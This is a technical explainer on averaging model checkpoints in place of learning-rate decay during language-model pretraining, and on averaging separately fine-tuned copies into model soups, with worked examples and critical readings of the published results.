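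The relation also works in reverse. For any scales between 1 and 0 that never rise, the matching checkpoint weights are

cₖ = wₖ, cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁ for the checkpoints in between, and c₀ = 1 − w₁

One popular decay curve, 1 − √x, where x is the share of the decay completed, drops quickly at first and then slowly. For four checkpoints, its scales are about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13. An average that imitates it therefore gives the oldest checkpoint the most weight, with weights of 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13 from oldest to newest. An EMA favours recent checkpoints, so its scales stay high for most of the window and fall steeply at the end.

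The identity is exact only for the updates that the run made. With real decay, the first smaller step would have left the weights in a different place, where the gradients would have been different too. In the earlier example, a single weight halves its distance to a minimum at 0 with every step, visiting 8, 4, 2 and 1, with an average of 3.75. Scaling the updates 4, 2 and 1 by ¾, ½ and ¼ gives the same result, 8 − 3 − 1 − 0.25 = 3.75. But a run that really used ¾, ½ and ¼ of the learning rate would visit 8, 5, 3.75 and about 3.28. After its first step, it is farther from the minimum than the original run was, so its later gradients are larger and it ends up closer to the minimum than the average does. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether averaging can replace decay in a real network.

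### Why a team might want to skip decay

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve over the whole run, so the team has to fix the length of the run in advance. The more flexible warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the learning rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only in the last part. The team still has to decide when the decay starts, how long it lasts and what shape it has. If more data arrive after the decay, the team has to go back to the checkpoint from before the decay and loses the compute spent on it.

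With a constant learning rate, training can continue indefinitely, and averaging recent checkpoints gives a usable model at any point. The team can also try many averaging windows and weightings on the same saved checkpoints, while testing each new decay schedule requires more training.

### Evidence from large language models

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, the ByteDance team averaged checkpoints of models with up to 200 billion weights. Most were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In the constant phase of a WSD schedule, averages did much better than single checkpoints. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, averaging raised the score of a model that uses 10 of its 100 billion weights per token from 54.3 to 61.6 points. A smaller model, which uses 1.3 of its 13 billion weights, improved from 31.1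 to 36.6. An ordinary model with 70 billion weights, all used for every token, improved from 50.6 to 57.9.

These gains are over checkpoints at a high learning rate, which are noisy and which nobody would normally release. To compare averaging with decay, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the 13-billion-weight model from the 1.4-trillion-token point for another 250 billion tokens, one with a constant learning rate and one with decay. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints were clearly better than the decayed copy at first and about equal to it later. The early lead is unsurprising, since the decayed copy's learning rate was still high. The later tie matters more, but it comes from only one model size.

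Li and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints and the interval between them. For the 13-billion-weight model, they averaged ten checkpoints spaced 4, 8, 16 or 32 billion tokens apart. After 204 billion tokens of training, the averages at the two longest intervals, 16 and 32 billion, were worse than the latest checkpoint. Ten checkpoints 16 billion tokens apart reach back 144 billion tokens, to when the model was still changing fast. (At the 32-billion interval, only six checkpoints were available.) The interval mattered less later in training.

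The best interval between checkpoints was about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, 8 billion for one with 13 billion and 80 billion for one with 100 billion. Li and colleagues connect the longer intervals to the larger batches used for larger models. Ten checkpoints spanned 36 billion tokens for the smallest of these models and 720 billion for the largest. Averaging more checkpoints helped once training was complete. At an interval of 8 billion tokens, an average of three scored nearly one point less than an average of fifteen.

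Tian and colleagues at Ant Group compared averaging with learning rate decay at a larger scale. Their model had 16.3 billion weights, of which it used 1.4 billion per token. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then switched to higher-quality data for another 400 billion tokens. For one copy, they decayed the learning rate along the 1 − √x curve, and for the other, they kept it constant and saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for averaging. The benchmark scores were as follows.

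| Final model | General knowledge | Language | Mathematics | Code | Professional knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real decay | 69.06 | 67.78 | 57.49 | 64.88 | 53.46 | 62.67 |
| EMA | 69.05 | 67.64 | 58.81 | 64.19 | 54.44 | 63.01 |
| Plain average | 70.22 | 68.67 | 58.81 | 65.58 | 56.04 | 63.95 |
| Average imitating 1 − √x | 70.27 | 68.26 | 59.65 | 65.70 | 55.42 | 64.06 |

The plain average beat decay by 1.3 points overall. The paper's abstract gives gains of 3.5% on MATH (competition mathematics), 2.9% on HumanEval and 5.5% on MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). In the detailed results, the plain average gained 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 points on these tests, which are relative gains of 3.5%, 2.3% and 4.4%. The abstract's figures for HumanEval and MMLU-Pro are therefore too high for this model.

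The 1.3 points probably overstate the advantage as well. For each method, Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average benchmark score. They had more candidates to choose from for averaging, because they tried several window lengths, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

The averaged model also had a higher language-modelling loss than the decayed one, 0.697 compared with 0.675. Tian and colleagues interpret the higher loss and better benchmark scores together as a sign of better generalisation. They may be right, but the choice between the two models still depends on whether they are judged by loss or by benchmark scores.

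Part of the advantage remained after fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. The averaged model then scored 64.07 overall and the decayed one 62.90, though the averaged model was slightly worse on code. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that leaving out decay in pretraining helps later fine-tuning. The ByteDance team found a smaller effect when it started further training from an average instead of the latest checkpoint. Loss was slightly lower at first, but the two runs converged. One large model gained about two points on several tests after fine-tuning, but the team could not reproduce gains of that size with other models.

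Tian and colleagues found that the length of the window mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. Longer windows were better, with diminishing returns. With the window fixed at 80 billion tokens, the overall score was 60.3 for a single checkpoint, 62.8 for two, 63.4 for four, 63.8 for eight and 63.6 for sixteen. Two checkpoints provided most of the gain, and sixteen did no better than eight.

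The EMA performed worst of the three averages, and lengthening the window hardly changed its performance. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decay it imitates. A simpler explanation is that an EMA gives old checkpoints almost no weight, so its effective window stays short however many checkpoints it includes.

### Recovering from a loss spike

Averaged checkpoints can also be used to restart a failed run. In large runs the loss sometimes jumps and never comes back down. Li and colleagues provoked such a spike in a model with 3.3 billion weights by setting a very high learning rate of 0.006. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the spike and resumed training from the average. The new run passed the point of the spike and continued normally.

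They compared this run only with the one that had collapsed. Restarting from a single earlier checkpoint, perhaps with a lower learning rate or without the batch before the spike, might also have worked. Averaging is reasonable to try because it needs only saved checkpoints, but a team should also try the single checkpoint before crediting the average.

### Training without a planned end

*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by asking whether one training run with no planned end could match, at every point, a separate run planned to end at that point.

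They trained language models with 150 and 300 million weights and measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla budget, a widely used rule of about 20 tokens per weight. For the smaller model, they trained separate cosine runs for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times this budget and tuned the learning rate for each length. For the larger model, the longest run was 16 times the budget. The best loss at each length became the target. A single cosine run planned for the full length had a much higher loss than the target at earlier points, because its learning rate was still high there.

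The competing run kept its learning rate constant after a short warmup and maintained an EMA whose window grew with the run. At step t the decay factor was

βₜ = 2^(−25/t)

which gives the EMA a half-life of t/25, or 4% of the training so far. For large t this is almost the same as a power-function average in which weights from step k have a share proportional to k¹⁶, with a relative width of about 5%. A second run lowered its learning rate slowly, in proportion to √(α/(t + α)) with α = 51,200 steps, and used the same EMA. Neither rule depends on when training stops.

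Both runs stayed close to the target. To make the test realistic, Meterez and colleagues also chose the settings by the loss at 4 times the Chinchilla budget and kept them fixed after that. The 150-million-weight model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above the target with a constant learning rate, or 0.0041 with the slow decay. The 300-million-weight model had a lower loss than the target at every later length they tested. These settings were worse than cosine at the shortest length.

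A difference of 0.005 in loss changes perplexity by only about half a per cent. The learning-rate search was also coarse. Neighbouring rates were about three times apart, and the constant-rate runs used the largest one tried. A finer search could shift the result slightly in either direction, so the safest reading is a tie.

Meterez and colleagues also work out when a constant learning rate should be enough. They study linear regression in which the curvature of the k-th direction is proportional to k⁻ᵃ, and that direction's contribution to the initial loss is proportional to k⁻ᵇ. Earlier work had shown that if b is no larger than a, a constant learning rate with averaging improves at the best possible rate for a run of any length. For b between a and 2a, they prove that the average does so, up to logarithmic factors, if the learning rate falls in proportion to

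1/t^γ, with γ = 1 − a/b

With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the learning rate should fall as the fourth root of time. A larger b means that more of the loss lies in steep directions, which the model learns early. The remaining loss is mostly noise, so smaller steps become useful sooner. If much of the loss lies in flat directions, large steps remain useful for longer.

### Where decay still wins

Two studies came to a different conclusion. Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained language models at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights over a fixed window. According to a summary by Meterez and colleagues, averaging improved the models throughout training but did not fully close the gap to learning rate decay.

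Ajroldi and colleagues, whose time savings came from averaging on top of a decaying schedule, also tried replacing decay with averaging on all seven of their tasks. Even with heavily tuned averages, averaging without decay gave worse final scores than decay on every task except the reconstruction of medical scans, where results varied a lot between runs. On two tasks, the average reached the target score at a constant learning rate but took longer than the other methods. Using decay and averaging together gave the best results.

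Experiments on one speech-recognition model fit the idea that averaging and learning-rate decay have the same effect. Ajroldi and colleagues trained it with the learning rate kept high, halved by the end, or reduced to zero. Averaging helped a great deal when the rate stayed high and very little when it fell to zero. Averages taken partway through a long run also performed about as well as shorter runs that had finished their decay.

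Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

**Window length.** A fixed window becomes a smaller share of the run as training continues, but the best window usually grows as progress slows. Hägele and colleagues' fixed window may therefore have been too short for their longer runs, while the window in *Anytime Pretraining* grew automatically. This doesn't explain Ajroldi and colleagues' results, since they tried many windows.

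The best peak learning rate for a decaying schedule may be too high for a run whose rate never decays. Ajroldi and colleagues generally kept optimiser settings that had already worked well with decay, whereas Meterez and colleagues tuned the constant-rate runs separately. Tian and colleagues tried several averaging windows but only one decay length. Each of these choices favours the method that the study found to be better.

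**Batch size.** Larger batches make the gradients less noisy, which leaves less noise for decay to remove. Meterez and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the batch size of the 150-million-weight model from 256 to 4,096 sequences. The constant learning rate with averaging then beat cosine at every training length except the shortest, and also beat the slow decay. Batches this large waste compute on such a small model, so the setting is useful as a test but not recommended for training. The result suggests that averaging replaces decay less well when the gradients are very noisy.

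Averaging showed its clearest advantage over learning-rate decay when Tian and colleagues switched to better data for the last 400 billion tokens. Without a switch, the two methods gave nearly the same results. They were compared at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, each time with the learning rate decayed over 100 billion tokens in one model and four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion averaged in the other.

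The identity suggests a reason for the difference. A 1 − √x decay to zero over 400 billion tokens shrinks the updates to a third of their full size on average. A plain average of the last 12 checkpoints covers only the last 275 billion tokens, so it leaves the updates from the first 125 billion tokens of better data at full size and halves the rest on average, for a mean scale of about 0.66. If the gradients were similar, the averaged model would have learned about twice as much from the better data. Starting the decay later might have given the decayed model the same benefit.

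The two teams with the largest models mostly compared benchmark scores, while Meterez and colleagues compared loss. Ant Group's averaged model did better on benchmarks than the model trained with learning rate decay but had a worse loss, so the same experiment could favor either averaging or decay, depending on the measure.

The results support averaging as a close substitute for decay in language models trained on a single pass through their data. They don't establish that averaging is better when the data stay the same, and Ajroldi and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the two perform equally in other kinds of model. Averaging is most useful for judging a run in progress, because an average shows roughly how good the model would be after a decay. Tian and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of training for five trial decays, and matched the results with averages that needed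 no extra training.

A team that wants to know whether its model needs learning rate decay can copy the design of Wang and colleagues. They trained small language models at the peak learning rate for 90% of the run and then split it into two branches. One branch decayed the learning rate over the final 10%, and the other kept it constant and saved ten checkpoints, 500 steps apart. Both branches start from the same weights and use the same amount of compute, so the comparison is fair as long as the team puts equal effort into choosing the decay and the averaging window.

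### Combining a weaker decay with a partial average

Tian and colleagues saw no benefit from combining learning rate decay with checkpoint averaging. Averaging checkpoints saved while the learning rate decayed did not improve on decay alone. Starting the decay from an averaged model gave an early advantage, but it had disappeared by the end of the decay.

Ousherovitch and Wang reached a different result in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*. They mix the average with the last checkpoint and tune the average's share, α, together with the final learning rate. Setting α = 1 gives the full average.

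Near a minimum, the expected excess loss R of the mixture is

R(α) = R(0) + α × (lag − noise) + ½α² × (d² + v)

All four quantities take the curvature of the loss into account. *Lag* is the cost of moving towards older weights, and *noise* is the benefit of cancelling random error. For small shares, only their difference matters. The term d² is the squared distance between the expected last checkpoint and the expected average, and v is the variance of the random difference between them. If the noise term is larger than the lag term, the best share is

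α = (noise − lag)/(d² + v)

or 1 if this fraction is greater than 1.

For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 1, and the last of four checkpoints has an expected position at distance 1 from the minimum, while the average's is at distance 2 on the same side. Each checkpoint also has an independent random error with variance 4. The lag term is then 1, the noise term is 3, d² is 1 and v is 3, so the best share is ½. The last checkpoint and the full average both have an expected excess loss of 2.5, but an equal mix of the two has 2.0.

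Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on a 12-layer language model with 286 million weights. The usual schedule lowered the learning rate to 5% of its peak and held it there. They averaged the last eight checkpoints, saved 32 steps apart, and repeated the experiment with five different data orders. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one byte of text.

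The best share was 0.40, which lowered the loss by 0.0008. The full average raised it by 0.0007, partly because the model was still learning quickly. It trained for 3,000 steps on about 98 million tokens, or a third of a token per weight, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla rule. The eight checkpoints covered 7.5% of the run, so the average lagged considerably. The harm from full averaging may not carry over to models trained for much longer.

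They then raised the lowest learning rate to 10% and 15% of the peak. The table gives the change in loss compared with the last checkpoint of the usual schedule, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Lowest learning rate | Last checkpoint | Mixture with α = 0.55 | Best share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of peak | 0 | −0.0007 | 0.40 |
| 10% of peak | +0.0009 | −0.0012 | 0.55 |
| 15% of peak | +0.0038 | −0.0016 | 0.70 |

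Raising the final learning rate made the last checkpoint worse but the averaged model better. The averaged model's improvement was within the margin of error when the rate went from 5% to 10%, and slightly outside it from 5% to 15%. A team that tunes its learning rate on the last checkpoint would choose 5% and miss the better averaged model.

The decay identity explains the direction of the effect. Consider a final step that moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ − ηg, and mix the result with the average of these two points. The mixture is

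θ₀ − (1 − α/2) × ηg

so it contains only a share 1 − α/2 of the step. To move the released model by the best amount, the learning rate has to be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α/2). With full averaging of the two points, it should double.

The same pattern appeared when AdamW replaced the original mix of two optimisers, though the effect was about half as large. The exact averaging method mattered less. At the 10% setting, the mixture with α = 0.55 improved on the last checkpoint for all nine combinations of the number of checkpoints and their spacing. The full average was much more sensitive to these choices and did clear harm with the longest window. But an ordinary exponential weighting of the same eight checkpoints, with β = 0.75, achieved over 90% of the mixture's gain. The gain evidently comes from favouring recent weights, which an EMA with a suitable window also does.

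Averaging only the large matrices inside the network's layers, which make up 30% of the weights, preserved about 95% of the gain at the 5% and 10% settings. This could save storage in a large run. Ousherovitch and Wang also tuned separate shares for different parts of the network, but this improved the loss by only about a further 0.0001. The best share for the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers, was zero.

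There is little evidence at larger scale. In three runs of a 22-layer model, a final learning rate of 15% with α = 0.70 lowered the loss from 0.7202 to 0.7196 at the same training length. The model is part of a public contest to reach the quality of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The three runs' average benchmark score passed the contest's threshold, but only one run passed it on its own.

### Using the average in the updates

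In all the methods above, training proceeds as if the average didn't exist. Schedule-Free training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in *The Road Less Scheduled* (2024), removes this separation. It keeps two sets of weights: z, which takes the optimiser's steps at a constant learning rate, and x, the running average of z. Each step has three parts:

1. Mix the two sets: y = (1 − β) × z + β × x, typically with β around 0.9.
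2. Compute the gradient at y, and use it to update z.
3. Add the new z to the average x.

The finished model is x. Because y is close to x, the gradients are computed near the average rather than at a noisy point some distance away, so the average changes which gradients the run computes. This addresses the main weakness of the decay identity, which is that an ordinary average can only rescale gradients from a run whose learning rate never decayed.

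Ajroldi and colleagues note that Schedule-Free training performed strongly on the benchmark where their own averages failed to replace learning rate decay. They conclude that averages kept apart from training are not enough for these tasks, and that fully replacing decay requires something like Schedule-Free. However, a badly chosen setting can harm the whole run, as with PACE, and a team cannot try other averaging windows afterwards on the same trajectory.

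### Going beyond the latest average

*Extra-Merge* starts from the observation that an average lags behind the run. If successive averages move steadily in one direction, continuing a little farther in that direction might lower the loss without any more training. The method works as follows:

1. Take the four latest averages and find the direction in which they vary most, using principal component analysis.
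2. Start at the newest average and move along this direction in small steps. Each step is a tenth of the distance between the last two averages.
3. Measure the validation loss after each step, and stop when it is higher than at the start.
4. Keep the weights with the lowest loss.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed the method, give two reasons to expect the averages to move in a steady direction. First, the loss along the line between two neighbouring checkpoints was lowest in the middle, as it would be if the weights were jumping from side to side across a valley. Between two neighbouring averages, the loss fell steadily from the older to the newer. Second, a single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variance among five successive averages of eight checkpoints.

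The second observation is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 94% cannot distinguish steady progress from drift. Successive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, so they form a smooth path almost regardless of what the checkpoints do. Even a purely random walk in many dimensions, averaged in the same way, produces a dominant direction, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues argue. Its first direction accounts for about 96% of the variance among five successive averages.

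The better evidence is that the extrapolated weights had a lower validation loss than plain averages for GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. With the public checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the mean score on four reasoning benchmarks was 56.9 for the latest checkpoint, 57.1 for a plain average and 57.5 for the extrapolated model. However, Zhou and colleagues used that mean score to choose how far to extrapolate, so part of the 0.4-point gain over the plain average may come from selecting on the test. Choosing the distance on one set of held-out data and measuring the gain on another would avoid this problem.

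The ByteDance experiments don't support the claim that plain averages are superior to EMAs. *Extra-Merge* cites the experiments as strong evidence for this claim and uses plain averages as its starting points. After 204 billion tokens, the best average gave later checkpoints linearly larger weights, and an EMA with β = 0.8 did better than one with β = 0.9. Later in training, the differences between the weightings almost disappeared. Li and colleagues chose plain averages because they are simple and stable.

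### Averages in released models

In practice, developers of large models have tended to combine the two methods. SK Telecom describes the recipe for its language model A.X K2 as a form of the Ant Group method, which replaces decay, but A.X K2 went through a long decay first. The learning rate stayed at its peak of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first 6.4 trillion tokens. It then fell to 7 × 10⁻⁵ over 1.4 trillion tokens of more demanding data, and to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak, while the model learned to handle longer texts. It stayed at that level until the end of pretraining.

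SK Telecom then averaged the last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart. Together they spanned 8 billion tokens, about 0.1% of pretraining. The team included the weights of the routers, which decide which experts process each token, and found this better than leaving them out. It reports that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints, but doesn't say by how much.

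SK Telecom states that it used 1 − √x weights and that these favour recent checkpoints. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, these weights favour older checkpoints, with the oldest of six getting about 41% of the total and the newest about 9%. The order probably made little difference with such a short window and a low learning rate. It could matter with a high learning rate or a longer window, so a team copying the recipe should print the averaging weights and check them first.

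NVIDIA used a window of 500 billion tokens for Nemotron 3 Super. This was 2% of the run, about twenty times the share that SK Telecom used.

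## Averaging several fine-tuned models

Checkpoints from a single run share most of their training, so they also share many errors, which averaging can't remove. Separately fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model share fewer errors. Averaging their weights to make a model soup can therefore improve performance more than averaging checkpoints from one run, provided that the copies have stayed in the same low-loss region.

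### The recipe

A team can make a soup from the copies left over from a search for good training settings, or train copies for the purpose. The steps are:

1. Choose one pretrained model. If the task needs a new final layer, give every copy the same starting values for it.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same task with different settings, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs, the random seed and the random distortions applied to the training images.
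3. Measure every copy on held-out data and rank the copies from best to worst.
4. Average the weights of all or some of the copies.
5. Test the result on data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

Wortsman and colleagues, who introduced model soups in 2022, describe three ways to carry out step 4. A uniform soup averages all the copies equally. It doesn't require ranking them, but a few bad copies can make the soup perform badly.

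A greedy soup starts with the best copy and works down the ranking. The program adds each copy to the average on trial, measures the new average on the held-out data, and keeps the copy only if accuracy does not fall. Suppose a team has four copies, A to D:

| Copy | Its own accuracy (%) | Average on trial | Accuracy of that average (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | A | 80.0 | start |
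| B | 79.6 | A, B | 80.6 | keep |
| C | 79.3 | A, B, C | 80.2 | reject |
| D | 78.9 | A, B, D | 80.8 | keep |

The soup is (A + B + D)/3. On its own, copy C is more accurate than D, but including it makes the average worse, perhaps because a loss barrier separates it from A and B.

Because it starts from the best copy and never accepts a drop, a greedy soup is at least as accurate as the best copy on the held-out data. This is no guarantee for other data, especially if the held-out set is small. The result also depends on the order, since a rejected copy gets no second chance. The method takes 2k − 1 evaluations for k copies, and needs only two sets of weights in memory. When the soup already has m ingredients, the trial average is

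(m × current soup + new copy)/(m + 1)

A learned soup adjusts the mixing coefficients by gradient descent on held-out data. It can use one coefficient per copy, or a separate one for each layer of each copy. This method requires holding all the copies in memory at once, which is impractical for large networks.

Gradient descent lowers the loss, but users usually care about accuracy or some other score. In language-model fine-tuning, the mixture with the lowest loss may not have the best score. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Model Fusion through Bayesian Optimization in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a large discrepancy between loss and score, and chose their mixtures with a search method that doesn't need gradients. Ranking and testing the copies by the score that matters in use avoids this problem in a greedy soup.

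### Results for image and text classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues used their 72 copies of CLIP to compare several kinds of soup with single models and ensembles. The table, sorted by ImageNet accuracy, gives per cent accuracy on ImageNet and the average over five distribution-shifted test sets.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, one coefficient per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
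| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup, one coefficient per copy | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy soup, random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.65 percentage points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points on the shifted data. The selection used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the larger gain on the shifted data does not come from selecting models for robustness. The uniform soup did best on the shifted data but was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, because it included some poor models.

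The two best single models were half a point apart in accuracy on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted data. Held-out accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of a single model's accuracy on unfamiliar images. A team that deploys one model from its search is relying partly on luck, and it can reduce that reliance by deploying a soup instead.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 copies of ALIGN, another model pretrained on captioned images. The greedy soup again kept five models and gained 0.5 points on ImageNet. Here the uniform soup also beat the best single model, since all 12 copies were good. In most searches that varied only one setting, averaging only the two copies at the ends of the range was enough to beat the best single model.

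The record of 90.94% came from ViT-G, a large vision transformer pretrained on about three billion labelled images. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned copies. The fair baseline is the copy with the best held-out accuracy, because a team would choose that one in practice. It reached 90.72% on ImageNet, so the soup gained 0.22 points. On the shifted data the soup gained 0.64 points (85.02% compared with 84.38%). The paper's opening table instead compares the soup with the copy that had the best test-set accuracy, 90.78%. An ensemble matched the soup on ImageNet, with 90.93%, but reached only 84.33% on the shifted data.

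Gains on text were smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies each of BERT and T5, two language models, for each of four classification tasks:

| Task | BERT, best single | BERT, greedy soup | T5, best single | T5, greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.3 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
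| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

Most of these differences are too small to count as evidence. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so each of the two gains on it amounts to two more correct answers. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between copies of BERT, which could explain why some BERT soups gained nothing, since the greedy method would reject a copy separated by a barrier from those already in the soup.

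Soups also improved accuracy less when the pretraining was narrower. Wortsman and colleagues tried a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a labelled dataset far smaller than the web-scale data used for CLIP and ALIGN. The greedy soup still improved ImageNet accuracy, but less than it did with those two models.

### Choosing the ingredients

The best models to average are accurate but make different errors. The simplest way to get different errors is to change only the random seed between fine-tuning runs. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP on ImageNet this way and averaged different numbers of them. They then measured how far each average was from the average of all 50, which they treated as the centre.

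| Copies averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

The distances are almost exactly what independent random errors would give. Accuracy also follows the 1/k rule for the variance quite well. Under this rule, two copies should give about half of the gain available from 50, and the measured share was 60% on ImageNet and 56% on the shifted data. Five copies gave more than 85% of the gain. If the copies differ only in their random seeds, there is little reason to train more than a handful.

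Changing other settings makes the copies differ more. Wortsman and colleagues measure the difference by the angle φ between two updates, where an update is the change from the pretrained weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned ones:

cos φ = (θ₁ − θ₀)·(θ₂ − θ₀) / (‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ × ‖θ₂ − θ₀‖)

An angle of 0° means both copies moved in the same direction, and an angle of 90° means neither moved at all in the other's direction. Varying the learning rate, the random seed or the image distortions produced wider angles, and pairs with wider angles gained more from averaging.

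That gain is over the mean accuracy of the two models, which is an easier standard than the better model. In the quadratic approximation, a wider angle raises it automatically. If both updates have length ℓ and the curvature h is the same in every direction, the average's loss is below the mean loss by

¼hℓ²(1 − cos φ)

which is twice as much at 90° as at 60°.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, used the stricter standard and came to the opposite conclusion. They merged about 2,400 pairs drawn from 70 of Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP models and compared each result with the better model of the pair. Many merges were worse on both ImageNet and the shifted data, and those that improved on both tended to come from pairs with well-aligned updates. They then built a soup by starting with the best model and adding models whose updates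 were similar enough to those of the models already included. This soup performed about as well as an ordinary greedy soup and needed held-out data only to find the first model.

Differences in quality probably explain much of the disagreement. The 70 models include some weak ones, and a copy trained at a very high learning rate is likely to be both inaccurate and poorly aligned with the rest. Filtering for alignment would then remove bad models. The merging method also matters. These pairs were merged with Model Stock, which moves the result towards the pretrained weights when the angle is wide.

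Diversity seems to help when the models are about equally good. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained five branches of a language model from the same checkpoint and used only branches whose training loss was within 1% of the baseline's. Pairs with less similar directions gained more from mixing (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.80). The exact figure is uncertain because there were only ten pairs, all made from the same five branches.

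The practical rule is to vary the settings within the range in which each copy still performs well. For the learning rate, this means moderate values, because very low ones leave the copies too similar and very high ones can put barriers between them. Varying only one setting doesn't guarantee success. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from uniform averages of such models.

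Even different learning rates sometimes produce nearly identical models. Chung, An and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, found this with Fast-BEV, a network that locates objects around a car from six cameras. An ordinary soup gave only marginal gains. In each of three copies, they then zeroed a random selection from the smallest 20% of weights in every layer, and fine-tuned the copies for a few epochs so that the weights could recover. The copies ended up farther apart, but there was still no barrier between them.

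The average of these three copies scored 1.8% higher than the original network on clean images. The paper's largest reported gain, 33.8%, was on images with severe noise, where the detection score rose from 0.077 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. This relative gain is large mainly because the original score was so low.

Each model in a soup can itself be an average of weights from its own training run. For each ViT-G run, Wortsman and colleagues kept two exponential moving averages, one with a short window (β = 0.999) and one with a long window (β = 0.9999999). The long-window average was usually the better single model, but soups and ensembles were both better when made from the short-window averages.

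They don't explain this, but the trade-off between noise and lag suggests a reason. A soup removes much of the noise that a long window would remove, but it can't remove the lag, because every ingredient lags in a similar direction, towards the shared starting point. If the noise is independent between runs, a soup of k models divides the noise variance by k, and the best window for each ingredient becomes shorter by a factor of k^(1/3), or about 2.4 for 14 ingredients. A team that plans to make a soup should therefore save an average with a shorter window than it would choose for a single model.

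### Why diversity helps most on unfamiliar data

In the CLIP experiments, soups gained several times as much on shifted data as on ImageNet itself. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain this pattern by splitting the expected error of an averaged model into four parts. For M models and a squared-error loss,

expected error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M × covariance + locality term

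The parts refer to the models' predictions on the new data:

- **Bias** is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction of all the models that the training procedure could produce.
- **Variance** measures how much a single model's prediction varies around that mean.
- **Covariance** measures how far two models deviate from the mean in the same direction. If all the models make identical predictions, it equals the variance, and averaging achieves nothing.
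- **The locality term** grows with the square of the largest distance between a model's weights and the average. It limits the error of treating the averaged weights as if they were an ensemble.

The middle two parts correspond to the earlier formula for correlated errors in the weights. Suppose the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so a single model has an expected error of 5. Four checkpoints from one run might have a covariance of 3, so their average would have an expected error of 4.25. Models from four separate runs might have a covariance of only 1, which would lower the expected error of their average to 2.75.

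Distribution shift can increase either the bias or the variance. If the new data look different, for example sketches instead of photographs, the training data do little to determine a model's predictions on them. Models that make the same predictions on familiar images then make different ones on the new images, so the variance rises. Ramé and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks, in which the variance grows with a measure of the distance between the training images and the new ones.

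If the relation between images and labels changes between training and test, the models are wrong in the same way and the bias rises. In a standard example that uses coloured handwritten digits, colour predicts the label during training, but the relation is reversed in the test. Models that have learned to use colour all fail, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that averaging them doesn't help.

In the example with separate runs, suppose that a shift raises a single model's error from 5 to 13. If the whole increase is in the squared bias, the average of four models has an error of 10.75. If instead the variance and covariance have both tripled, the average has an error of 6.25.

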